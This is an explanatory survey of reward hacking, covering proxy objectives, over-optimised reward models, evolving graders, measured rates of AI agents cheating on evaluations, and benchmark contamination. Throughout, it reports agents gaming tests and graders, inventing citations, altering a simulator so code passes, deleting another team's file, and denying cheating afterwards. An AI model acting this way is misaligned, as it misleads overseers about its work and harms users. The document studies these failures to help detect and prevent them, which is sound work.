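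Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or is useless because it gives them all the same reward. Considering only policies that come close to the highest proxy reward doesn't help. If the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, some useful proxy is always unhackable without being equivalent to the true objective, but the designer still has to find it.

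The paper acknowledges that its definition is very strict. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change instead of washing dishes would have a low proxy reward and a high true reward, and that possibility alone would make the dishwashing reward hackable, even though a robot learning to wash dishes will not discover how to do this. A hackable proxy could lead an agent astray, but the theorem does not establish how often this happens.

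### How much a fixed objective would have to specify

A designer could try to include everything important in the score. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates how much information this would take if the designer has to fix the objective in advance. The paper considers objectives that score only outcomes, and an agent that knows its environment well enough to choose the policy with the highest expected score.

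Marklund and colleagues call any performance below a safety threshold catastrophic, and they place that threshold between the performance of two robots. The first follows a random, untrained policy and will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. The second is superintelligent and maximises a random reward function, so it might rearrange the world to suit that function. On this definition, only a competent agent is likely to cause a catastrophe.

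Their theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the true objective:

information ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*(*v*, *q*).

Here *p* is the largest average probability with which a capable agent can bring about any particular outcome. *D*(*v*, *q*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. It compares the safety threshold *v* with *q*, which is roughly the value of optimising an arbitrary objective.

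A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, and the designer wants to be certain of getting a safe one. Pointing to a safe outcome takes about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is roughly a thousand. Now suppose the outcomes fall into a million groups, and the agent will be able to reach only one group, but the designer doesn't know which. The agent will pick the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward, so the designer must make sure that the top outcome in every group is safe, which takes about 10 million bits.

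Ten million bits is only 1.25 megabytes, so the result is alarming only if outcomes are much harder to reach or safe ones are much rarer. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for an agent running a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These guesses may be too high, because the theorem requires only enough information to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far less than a full description of it.

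The theorem also assumes that the outcomes' values are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad doesn't help predict whether similar ones are. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters, with one value per cluster, but the clusters' values are still independent. They argue that the bound may stay just as high, because if one outcome in a cluster is out of reach, similar ones probably are too.

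This still leaves out most of the ways people express what they want. In one of Marklund and colleagues' examples, an agent manages software for a power grid and earns reward for preventing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A short rule against loosening the thresholds would cover a huge number of otherwise different outcomes. They agree that a designer can usually rule out any particular failure after identifying it, but think there are too many possible failures to list in advance. That seems right, but the theorem doesn't show how many short rules would be enough.

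### Limiting how far the agent optimises

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent still pursues the proxy, but it is now penalised for moving away from the best policies available without any information. They show that for any amount of information, however small, some combination of proxy and level of optimisation does better than those starting policies. The proof requires only that some of the starting policies may turn out to be better than others, but it doesn't provide a way to find the right level of optimisation.

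AI developers use a similar penalty when they train language models, to keep the new model close to an earlier one. *Controllable AI* (2026) points out that the penalty limits drift but does not fix a reward that is outdated or open to exploitation.

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why a proxy may work at first and then fail. They represent a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, and a reward function corresponds to a direction. Training on a proxy moves the point in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, this raises the true reward too, until the point reaches a side of the shape. The point then has to move along that side, which may lower the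 true reward.

For example, an agent might answer customers' questions for six hours a day. Easy questions take an hour and hard ones take two. The proxy is the number of questions answered, but the company cares only about the hard ones, because customers can solve the easy ones themselves. The angle between the two rewards is 45 degrees. At first the agent learns to answer more of both kinds, until it answers two of each and has no time left. After that, it can raise its score only by replacing a hard question with two easy ones, and it ends up answering six easy questions and no hard ones.

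Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop training, which requires the designer to set an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the example, the gain is 1.41 while the agent is learning to answer both kinds of question and 0.45 once it starts swapping one kind for the other. With a limit of 45 degrees, the threshold is 1, so training stops when the agent answers two questions of each kind. If the designer had wrongly set the limit at 10 degrees, the threshold would be 0.25 and training would continue until the agent answered no hard questions.

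The rule is also pessimistic. If the company had valued every question equally, stopping at two of each would have given it four answers a day instead of a possible six.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments such as grids and trees, with randomly drawn rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. Researchers have seen the same pattern with learned reward models. In the simulations, early stopping prevented the fall every time, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. That loss may be acceptable where a decline would be dangerous, but it is a lot to give up as a general policy.

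*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that fully optimising a proxy can be unsafe even when the proxy is very close to the true reward. Its example has the same structure as this one about going on holiday. Suppose an ordinary day is worth 0, a day of packing −1 and a day of holiday 20, and about 100 ordinary days pass after each holiday before the agent can pack again. Taking every holiday gives an average true reward of about 0.19 a day. Now suppose the proxy differs only in valuing packing at +1, because people who are packing seem to want to pack. Written as vectors of three values, the two rewards are less than 6 degrees apart. The agent can get a proxy reward of 1 a day by packing forever, compared with about 0.21 for taking every holiday, but its true reward is then −1 a day, the worst possible.

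This proxy leaves nothing out, but it fails because it also rewards preparation for what matters. The agent can repeat that preparation without limit but can rarely obtain the thing itself. Developers can make the same error when they infer rewards from people's choices, since people often choose something for what it leads to.

### Changing the proxy along the way

The evaluator could give the agent a new proxy instead of stopping it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add this to their model by letting the evaluator inspect the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the agent off.

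Without further assumptions, this achieves nothing. An agent might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue as soon as it receives any proxy, so the designer would have to switch it off at once to be safe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent wastes nothing, so that it lowers an attribute the proxy omits only to free resources for the attributes the proxy includes.

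The designer then chooses the proxy by looking at each attribute's sensitivity, which is how much utility an extra unit of resources would add if the agent spent it on that attribute. In the recommender example, an attribute at level *s* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*). This starts at 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the proxy should count revenue and engagement at first. By the time those two have reached 7, the sensitivities have reversed, and the designer should switch to a proxy that counts diversity and well-being.

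Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy consists of the *J* most sensitive attributes, any increase in the proxy also increases utility, as long as the world stays close enough to where it was when the designer chose them. The designer can therefore guarantee improvement by choosing again often enough that the agent doesn't move the world too far between updates. Suppose the designer inspects the service when revenue and engagement are at 4 and the other two attributes are at 5.8, which gives a utility of 19.7. If the agent pushes revenue and engagement to 7 before the next inspection, utility will have fallen to 16.

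The guarantee ends when the *J* + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, which can happen before utility reaches its maximum. Suppose three attributes are at 4 and a fourth is at 7.2, for a utility of 19.2. A proxy that counts only two of the low attributes may lead the agent to take resources from the third instead of from the more plentiful fourth. If the third falls to 2, utility drops to 18.6.

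This problem is solved if the agent must leave every attribute outside the proxy unchanged. The designer can then put the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy. Here the agent would bring the 7.2 and one of the 4s to 5.8 each, raising utility to 19.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating this step leads to the best possible outcome. But they acknowledge that it is hard to keep an agent from affecting a large and partly unknown set of things. The agent must also not interfere with the designer's ability to change the proxy.

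The model also requires the designer to know which attributes are most sensitive, including those too hard to measure to include in the proxy. This is difficult but not impossible, since people can often tell that their news feed has become monotonous even if they couldn't write a formula for diversity. But updating the proxy won't protect an attribute if nobody notices its decline.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, present a method for updating a reward during training. If a designer rewards simulated cars for their average speed, for example, the cars might learn to block a motorway's entrance ramps. The method trains an agent on the current reward, and a person then compares the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one already in use. These comparisons are used to learn a correction,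 which is added to the original reward before the agent is trained again. If the original reward ranked two runs wrongly, the method is designed to lower the reward for the worse run before raising it for the better one. This suits rewards that overvalue certain behaviour, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues believe cause most known cases of reward hacking.

On a set of tasks designed to produce reward hacking, the method matched or beat every alternative tested, and it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The comparisons came from a simulated person whose choices depended, with some randomness, on the true reward. The experiments therefore show that a few corrections can repair a bad proxy if the judge generally recognises bad behaviour, but they don't test whether real people would recognise it.

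This result is compatible with the bound on fixed objectives. The bound requires huge amounts of information because it assumes that the designer chooses the proxy without knowing which outcomes the agent can reach. An evaluator can learn this by watching the agent. In the example with a million groups of outcomes, a designer who knew which group was reachable would need about 10 bits instead of 10 million.

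Marklund and colleagues expect continual updating to help for this reason among others, but they leave for future work the question of when it would prevent a catastrophe. The answer must depend partly on whether the evaluator can foresee a failure or recover from it. A power company that learns from a blackout that its agent has loosened the safety thresholds can correct the reward only after the blackout has happened.

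## Learned graders, frozen and retrained

An evaluator who watches an agent can correct the scoring formula as faults appear, but many tasks have no such formula. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a reply helpful or a story good, although most readers can say which of two they prefer. AI developers therefore train graders on these preferences. They can freeze the grader before the agent starts training against it, or keep retraining it as the agent changes.

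### How a reward model learns from comparisons

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people to choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the scores of two answers A and B predict how often people will prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, people should prefer answer A to answer B 73 percent of the time if A scores one point more, and 88 percent of the time if it scores two points more. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the logarithmic loss on the choices people made. A reward model is therefore a forecaster of human choices trained with a strictly proper scoring rule. The rule encourages accurate forecasts for the kinds of pairs in the data, but answers that hardly ever appear there have almost no effect on the loss.

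The developers then train the agent to raise its score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard objective as the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a weight *w* times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the original. In the model that maximises this objective, the probability of each answer is its original probability multiplied by *e*^(*r*/*w*), where *r* is the answer's score, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller *w* allows more optimisation.

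### Why a good grader goes wrong

Suppose a model answers medical questions. Half its answers are sound, almost half are poor, and one in a thousand cites impressive studies that don't exist. A sound answer is worth 1 to the user, and the other two kinds are worth 0. The reward model scores sound and poor answers correctly. But a thousand comparisons contain only about two answers with invented studies, and in the rest of the data, answers that cite studies tend to win, so the reward model gives answers with invented studies a score of 5.

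| Stage | Sound | Poor | Invented studies | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Trained with *w* = 1 | 68% | 25% | 7% | 1.0 | 0.68 |
| Trained with *w* = 0.5 | 14% | 2% | 84% | 4.3 | 0.14 |

Mild optimisation helps, because the agent mostly replaces poor answers with sound ones. With stronger optimisation, the agent invents studies most of the time. The frozen reward model scored 99.9 percent of the original model's answers correctly, but it scores 84 percent of this agent's answers incorrectly.

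This reward model is supposed to measure everything people care about, unlike the proxies in the incomplete-proxy theorems, which failed because they left something out. It fails because the agent moves to a kind of answer on which the reward model had almost no data. Checking the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons before training the agent wouldn't reveal the problem, since those comparisons come from the original model too.

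Christiano and co-authors ran into this in 2017, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, the paper that did most to establish the method. People watched pairs of short video clips of an agent playing a game or controlling a simulated robot, and chose the clip they preferred. A reward predictor learned from their choices while the agent trained on its predictions, and people kept comparing new clips as the agent improved. To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers also tried training the predictor offline, using only comparisons collected at the start. For this test, they generated the choices from the true reward instead of asking people.

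With the offline predictors, the agent in the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Christiano and co-authors argued that this happened because the agent's behaviour had changed since the comparisons were made, and the predictor had captured only part of the true reward.

### Over-optimisation curves

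In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how this failure develops. Having people judge the agent at every stage would have been very expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then froze each proxy, optimised against it and tracked the gold model's score.

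They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model writes *n* answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far the answers had moved from the original model by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The change in the gold score fitted two formulas:

- best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
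- reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

The coefficient *α* describes how quickly quality improves at first, and *β* how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Their values differ between methods. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score keeps rising past both points.

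Suppose *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25 for best-of-*n*. The peak is then at *d* = 2, a divergence of 4. Picking the best of *n* answers gives a divergence of at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, a bound that *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses to compare ways of optimising. Reaching the peak therefore takes at least 147 answers per question, and losing the whole gain again would take about 24 million. A developer using best-of-*n* with a grader like this would run out of money long before losing the whole gain, but reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit.

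Gao and co-authors found that *α* and *β* changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and that larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Adding a divergence penalty to reinforcement learning didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, so in their experiments it worked much like stopping early. They also found that reinforcement learning moved much farther than best-of-*n* for the same improvement. An evaluator therefore can't use distance to judge which of two methods is more dangerous, because one may move far in directions where the grader is accurate while another concentrates on an exploit near its starting point. Wahi makes this point more generally.

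Later work has confirmed that the true score can rise and then fall, but also that it doesn't always do so. Karwowski and colleagues saw this pattern in about a fifth of their small simulations. Wahi describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and co-authors of optimisation without retraining the model. In that analysis, the true score can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on which answers the grader misjudges. A grader that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. Gao and co-authors' formulas are best read as a description of their own set-up, in which one model's judgements also defined true quality. A developer can't use them to predict where the peak will be for a different grader and real users.

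### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly replace human raters with a language model, often giving it a rubric, a written list of criteria. The model may score each answer directly or supply the comparisons used to train a reward model. This is much cheaper, but as Wang and colleagues point out, the agent then learns from one model's approximation of what people value, including that model's blind spots and preferences in wording.

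Some exploits need only surface features that graders tend to reward, such as length, a confident tone or agreement with the user. Others depend on what the grader doesn't check. If it checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem, a valid proof and a made-up argument that reach the same answer get the same score.

An agent can exploit a judge without any training. Wahi reports a case from a system in commercial use that finds defects and explains its findings. An automatic procedure repeatedly rewrote the system's instructions to find versions that a language-model judge scored more highly. One rewrite raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. The developer could read the new instructions and undo them, which is much harder with a change spread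 over billions of model weights. But a shortcut written into shared instructions affects every later task that uses them.

### How often agents cheat

Coding agents usually face fixed tests rather than judges, and since 2025 several groups have measured how often agents exploit these tests. Cheating is hard to tell from genuine success, so ImpossibleBench, by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, alters the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so any pass is a cheat. According to CAISI's *Background*, some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

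The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also searched the records of its own evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who describe the results, count a solution as cheating if it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task works in practice. They distinguish solution contamination, where a model finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't have looked, from grader gaming, where it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring. The model's intent doesn't matter under this definition, because the measurement is wrong either way.

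CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how three language models reviewed transcripts that were far too numerous for people to read. Each model checked every transcript against a rubric of known cheats, with examples of what to include and exclude, and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counted cases with an average confidence of at least 5. On a benchmark of repairs to real software, 0.1 percent of transcripts showed a success due to solution contamination and 0.2 percent showed one due to grader gaming. On a set of security tasks, the rate of grader gaming was 4.8 percent, because models crashed the target system instead of exploiting the intended weakness. These reviewers are also learned graders, but no agent had trained against their verdicts, and they might become less accurate if developers used those verdicts as a reward.

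Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for attempted as well as successful cheating in its cybersecurity tasks, where an agent must find a hidden sequence of characters while staying within stated limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the models afterwards was an unreliable way to detect cheating, because they didn't consistently admit it. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

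The widest range comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8 percent, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Gray Swan counts both fooling the scorer and crossing a boundary as cheating. Faisal describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

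| Evaluation | What counts as cheating | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | Passing tests that contradict the instructions | More than half of cases for some models |
| CAISI | A successful solution that depended on a cheat | 0.1 to 4.8% of records, by benchmark and type |
| AISI | Any detected attempt, successful or not | 7.8 to 14.1% of runs, by model |
| Gray Swan | Any run in which the agent cheated | 0.8 to 62.8% of runs, by model |

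These figures can't be combined into a single rate because the evaluations count different things and give agents different opportunities to cheat. For example, cheating is the only way to pass an impossible task but is unnecessary on an easy one. CAISI and AISI also describe their figures as lower bounds.

The evaluations differ on whether more capable models cheat more. ImpossibleBench found that they generally did, while AISI found no clear trend and concluded that the way a developer trains a model matters a good deal. Gray Swan's results fit AISI's view better, because one of the strongest models has the lowest cheating rate and two models from the same developer differ by more than 50 percentage points. Even a rate of 0.8 percent means about eight cheats per thousand runs, and a more capable agent's cheats may be harder to notice.

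### Retraining, step by step

If a frozen grader fails because the agent has moved away from its data, an obvious remedy is to collect data where the agent is now. Retraining repeats four steps:

1. Sample answers from the current agent.
2. Collect new judgements of those answers.
3. Update the reward model, or rewrite the rubric, to fit the judgements.
4. Train the agent against the new grader for a while, then go back to the first step.

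In the medical example, the agent trained with *w* = 0.5 invents studies in 84 percent of its answers. A new sample of 1,000 answers would therefore include about 840 examples of the grader's worst error, compared with one in the original data. Raters who check the references will mark these answers down, and the reward model will learn to score them 0 instead of 5. If the developers then train the original model again with the same *w*, the optimisation that did harm with the old grader will be useful, and 88 percent of the model's answers will be sound.

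The new judgements should supplement the old ones, not replace them. Only 2 percent of the new sample consists of plainly poor answers, so a grader trained on that sample alone could easily overrate such answers, and the agent might drift back to producing them. The timing of updates also matters, because until the next update users receive answers that exploit whatever flaws the agent has found in the grader.

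People already revise evaluation functions by hand when programs game them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by repeatedly changing them and keeping those that score well. The user supplies the evaluation function that computes the score, and AlphaEvolve can't modify it, but gaming was still a frequent problem. One program redefined what the length of a list meant, and one mathematician found that results that looked good often came from cheating. Before each experiment, a second AI system checked the evaluation function for known loopholes. It caught many common ones, but others emerged during the search. The mathematicians learned to start with a short run, see what went wrong, revise the evaluation function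 and start again before committing to runs lasting several days.

Besides closing loopholes, revising a score can give the search more guidance. One mathematician wanted a small set of planes that together cut every edge of a shape, but a score that counted only complete solutions gave the search almost nothing to go on. The team discussed giving partial credit for cutting most of the edges, but the mathematician pointed out that cutting 99 percent of them is a very different problem from cutting them all. They then considered combining partial credit with a high penalty for each missed edge. A strict score may be hard to game but also hard to learn from, so an evaluator may need to adjust how strict it is after seeing how the search behaves.

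Correcting the grader may not be enough when agents can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and a total of 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to see. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. When Vaid changed only the label on a cheat from "accepted" to "rejected", most agents copied it anyway.

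Agents also carried the habit over to new problems. Of the agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a fresh task with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those who had seen nothing. These agents learned from what they read during the task, without changing their weights, so the experiments don't show how retraining would affect them. But the results suggest that a developer who repairs a grader should also remove the old exploits from any record that agents share.

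### Frozen and updated graders compared

The offline test by Christiano and co-authors was an early comparison of a frozen grader with an updated one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made a more recent comparison in their experiments on repairing a faulty reward. In one of their four simulated tasks, managing a pandemic, the original reward left out the political damage lockdowns cause, so the agent kept strict rules in place when few people were infected. In another, giving insulin, the reward put too much weight on the cost of treatment, so the agent sacrificed the patient's health to save money.

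They scaled all results so that 0 is the performance of the reference policy, an existing, mediocre way of doing the task, and 1 is that of an agent trained on the true reward. One of the alternatives froze the faulty reward and penalised the agent for straying from the reference policy. Their updating method did better than this and ended above 0 on every task, so it had learned to do more than copy the reference policy. After two updates it was well ahead of all the alternatives on three of the tasks. On the fourth, controlling motorway traffic, it matched a method based on Christiano and co-authors' work, which learns a reward from scratch. Each result is an average of three runs.

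Several of the alternatives also updated the reward, but the performance of some often fluctuated or got worse as they received more comparisons, because a small change in the reward could cause a large change in behaviour. A developer who couldn't measure the true reward wouldn't have known when to stop. One method collected comparisons where the reward predictor was least certain, but failed to repair the reward even with many of them. Comparing the agent with the reference policy was more useful because it showed directly what the agent was doing wrong.

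The rule for fitting the correction, which lowers the worse run's score first, also mattered. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced it with a standard rule, the updated reward gave too much credit to the reference policy's mistakes, and performance was lower and less stable.

In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare frozen and updated graders for language models. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on creative writing and on playing characters in conversation, with a larger model grading its answers using a rubric. In their own method, EvoRS, a language-model designer reviews recent answers and their scores every five training steps, diagnoses what is going wrong with the grader and proposes several changes. It tests the old and new graders on the same answers, and keeps the old one unless a change fixes the problem without spoiling scores that were already good.

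The designer can change how the grader combines its criteria into a score, as well as the criteria themselves. Suppose a report scores 9 out of 10 on each of four criteria but contains invented statistics. Adding a fifth criterion for accuracy, on which it scores 2, lowers its average only to 7.6, which still beats an honest report that scores 7 on everything. Keeping the four criteria and deducting three points from the average for invented statistics would lower its score to 6, below the honest report.

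The table gives the final quality scores, averaged over three other language models acting as judges, and the share of answers that showed kinds of gaming defined in advance. The designer didn't know what these kinds were.

| Grader during training | Writing quality | Role-play quality | Gaming in writing | Gaming in role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.9 | 60.9 | 7.7% | 6.1% |
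| One frozen rubric | 56.3 | 59.9 | 13.8% | 7.4% |
| Frozen rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| Rubric with new criteria added (RLER) | 56.2 | 59.6 | 11.0% | 9.6% |
| Rubric built from comparing answers (OpenRS) | 56.4 | 58.6 | 10.1% | 8.8% |
| Whole grader updated (EvoRS) | 57.0 | 65.7 | 6.5% | 5.3% |

The fairest comparison is between EvoRS and the single frozen rubric, because EvoRS started from that grader. Updating the grader instead of freezing it added 0.7 points in writing and 5.8 in role-play. Training against either frozen grader made the model slightly worse at role-play than before training, as would be expected from over-optimisation. Li and colleagues got a similar result with a larger agent, which scored 64.5 on role-play before training, 62.0 after training with a frozen rubric for each prompt, and 66.4 after training with EvoRS. With a different model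 as the grader, the agent scored 62.8 after training with the frozen rubrics and 65.7 with EvoRS.

The RLER and OpenRS rows also compare updated graders with frozen ones. Both methods revise their criteria in response to the agent's answers, but neither scored higher on quality than the better of the two frozen rubrics on either task. They reduced gaming in writing, but gaming in role-play was slightly worse. When Li and colleagues restricted EvoRS to changing only its criteria, its role-play score fell from 65.7 to 61.2. Removing its option to reject all proposed changes lowered the score by 1.8 points. An evolving grader can therefore fail to outperform a fixed one if its updates change the wrong part of it or go through unchecked.

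Li and colleagues tested whether EvoRS's final grader would have worked just as well if it had been used from the beginning. They froze that grader and used it for an entire training run. The agent scored 60.6 on role-play quality, compared with 65.7 when the grader developed alongside it. In writing, the scores were closer, at 56.3 with the frozen grader and 57.0 with the developing one.

By contrast, when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues froze their final repaired reward and trained new agents on it, the reward worked reliably for those agents too. Training for longer than before gave equal or better results on the traffic and pandemic tasks, but performance on the insulin task eventually got worse.

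One possible explanation is that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fit each correction to all the comparisons collected so far, so the final reward still reflects the mistakes of early agents. EvoRS chooses each change for its effect on recent answers, and a grader adjusted to the subtle faults of a trained model may not give useful guidance to a model at the start of training. The difference in tasks may also matter. Each simulation has a definite true reward that a correction can approach, whereas a grader of role-played conversation may always have flaws to exploit. Neither paper tests these explanations, so it is unclear when developers can safely stop updating the grader.

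### When the agent and the grader share an error

Retraining fixed the medical example because the raters checked the references. If the new judgements came instead from a language model that also favoured answers citing invented studies, the reward model's score of 5 would not change, and 84 percent of the agent's answers would still cite studies that don't exist. A million more judgements from the same language model would make no difference. The reward model would agree with it almost perfectly, which a developer could easily mistake for success.

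Wang and colleagues make this objection to retraining in general, arguing that an agent and its grader often come to share blind spots as they adapt to each other, instead of removing them. This is most plausible when the agent, the grader and the source of new judgements are similar models trained on much of the same text. Bad judgements can also undo earlier progress. In a separate incident that Wahi describes, corrupted labels caused the automatic procedure for rewriting instructions to delete correct rules about compliance.

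The usual reply is to check the process against outside judgements. Wahi recommends keeping evidence of quality that is independent of the score being optimised, such as expert reviews or tests written by someone else. For a learned grader, developers could have people judge a random sample of the current agent's answers and use those judgements only to check the grader, not for training. With 400 comparisons, they could estimate how often the grader agrees with people to within about 5 percentage points. A steady fall in agreement would be a sign of over-optimisation, even while the score was rising.

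Such a check works best on errors that the agent already exploits often. If 84 percent of answers contain invented studies, checking a few will reveal the problem. If only one in a thousand does, a sample of 400 will miss it about two times out of three. The check would therefore catch exploits as they spread but rarely earlier, which may be too late if a single failure is very harmful.

People also make some of the same errors as the grader. Reward models learned to favour confident and agreeable answers partly because human raters did, and a rater who doesn't look up the references will score invented studies as highly as the model did. The grader has to be checked by someone with evidence it lacks, like the mathematicians who could verify AlphaEvolve's constructions themselves.

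There is little direct evidence on how well anchoring works. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a simulated judge, which is probably a better anchor than real people would be. The three final judges in EvoRS came from different developers and were not used in training, but they were also language models. Careful human checking is slow. If each of 400 comparisons takes ten minutes, one round takes about 67 hours, so developers who update a grader every five training steps could check only a few of its versions.

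## Public benchmarks, hidden tests and tests that are renewed

An automatic test with known answers avoids the errors of a learned grader, but developers can still game it if they know what will be on it. A high place on a benchmark's public ranking, or leaderboard, brings a company customers and investment. The set of tasks stays fixed, and often the developer games it, not the model. A score can mislead if the model has seen the questions, if the developer has submitted many versions and kept the luckiest, or if the developer has trained the model for the kinds of task on the test.

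### Leaked questions

A model that has trained on a benchmark's questions or answers may remember them, a problem known as contamination. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, has 500 tasks, each based on a fault that programmers had already reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets the report and the old code, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. But the original fixes are on the public internet, where model developers collect training text.

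OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for contamination. One model questioned three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which was another sign of contamination. One of these tasks required a setting that wasn't in the instructions, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which software version had introduced it.

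Engineers also examined 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed, and found serious faults in the tests or instructions of 82 of them (59.4 percent). The benchmark has 500 tasks, so a model that had never seen the answers might be unable to score much above 84 percent. The best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

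Scores on the successor's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation to use the benchmark. If that estimate is right, a model that scored 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. OpenAI had found much less contamination in this benchmark than in its predecessor, so keeping the tasks secret would not have solved the main problem.

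Agents with internet access can also cheat by looking up answers during the test. The US standards agency NIST reports that Scale AI caught models doing this. When the company blocked the website that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 percent.

### Repeated submissions

A test's scores can reveal information about its answers even if the answers stay secret. Suppose a contest has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and reports a score after every submission. Someone who knows none of the answers submits 100 lists of random guesses, most of which score between 48 and 52 percent. She reverses every answer on the lists that scored below 50 percent, then answers each question the way most of her lists do. Each list now agrees with the secret answers slightly more often than chance, so the combined list scores about 60 percent, although she would still get about 50 percent on new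 questions.

Kaggle, the data-science platform, limits how often people can submit and ranks the final entries on a second set of hidden answers. This protects the final ranking but not the public leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that reports a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. With a margin of 5 points, almost none of the 100 random lists would produce a new score, so the participant couldn't tell which ones to reverse.

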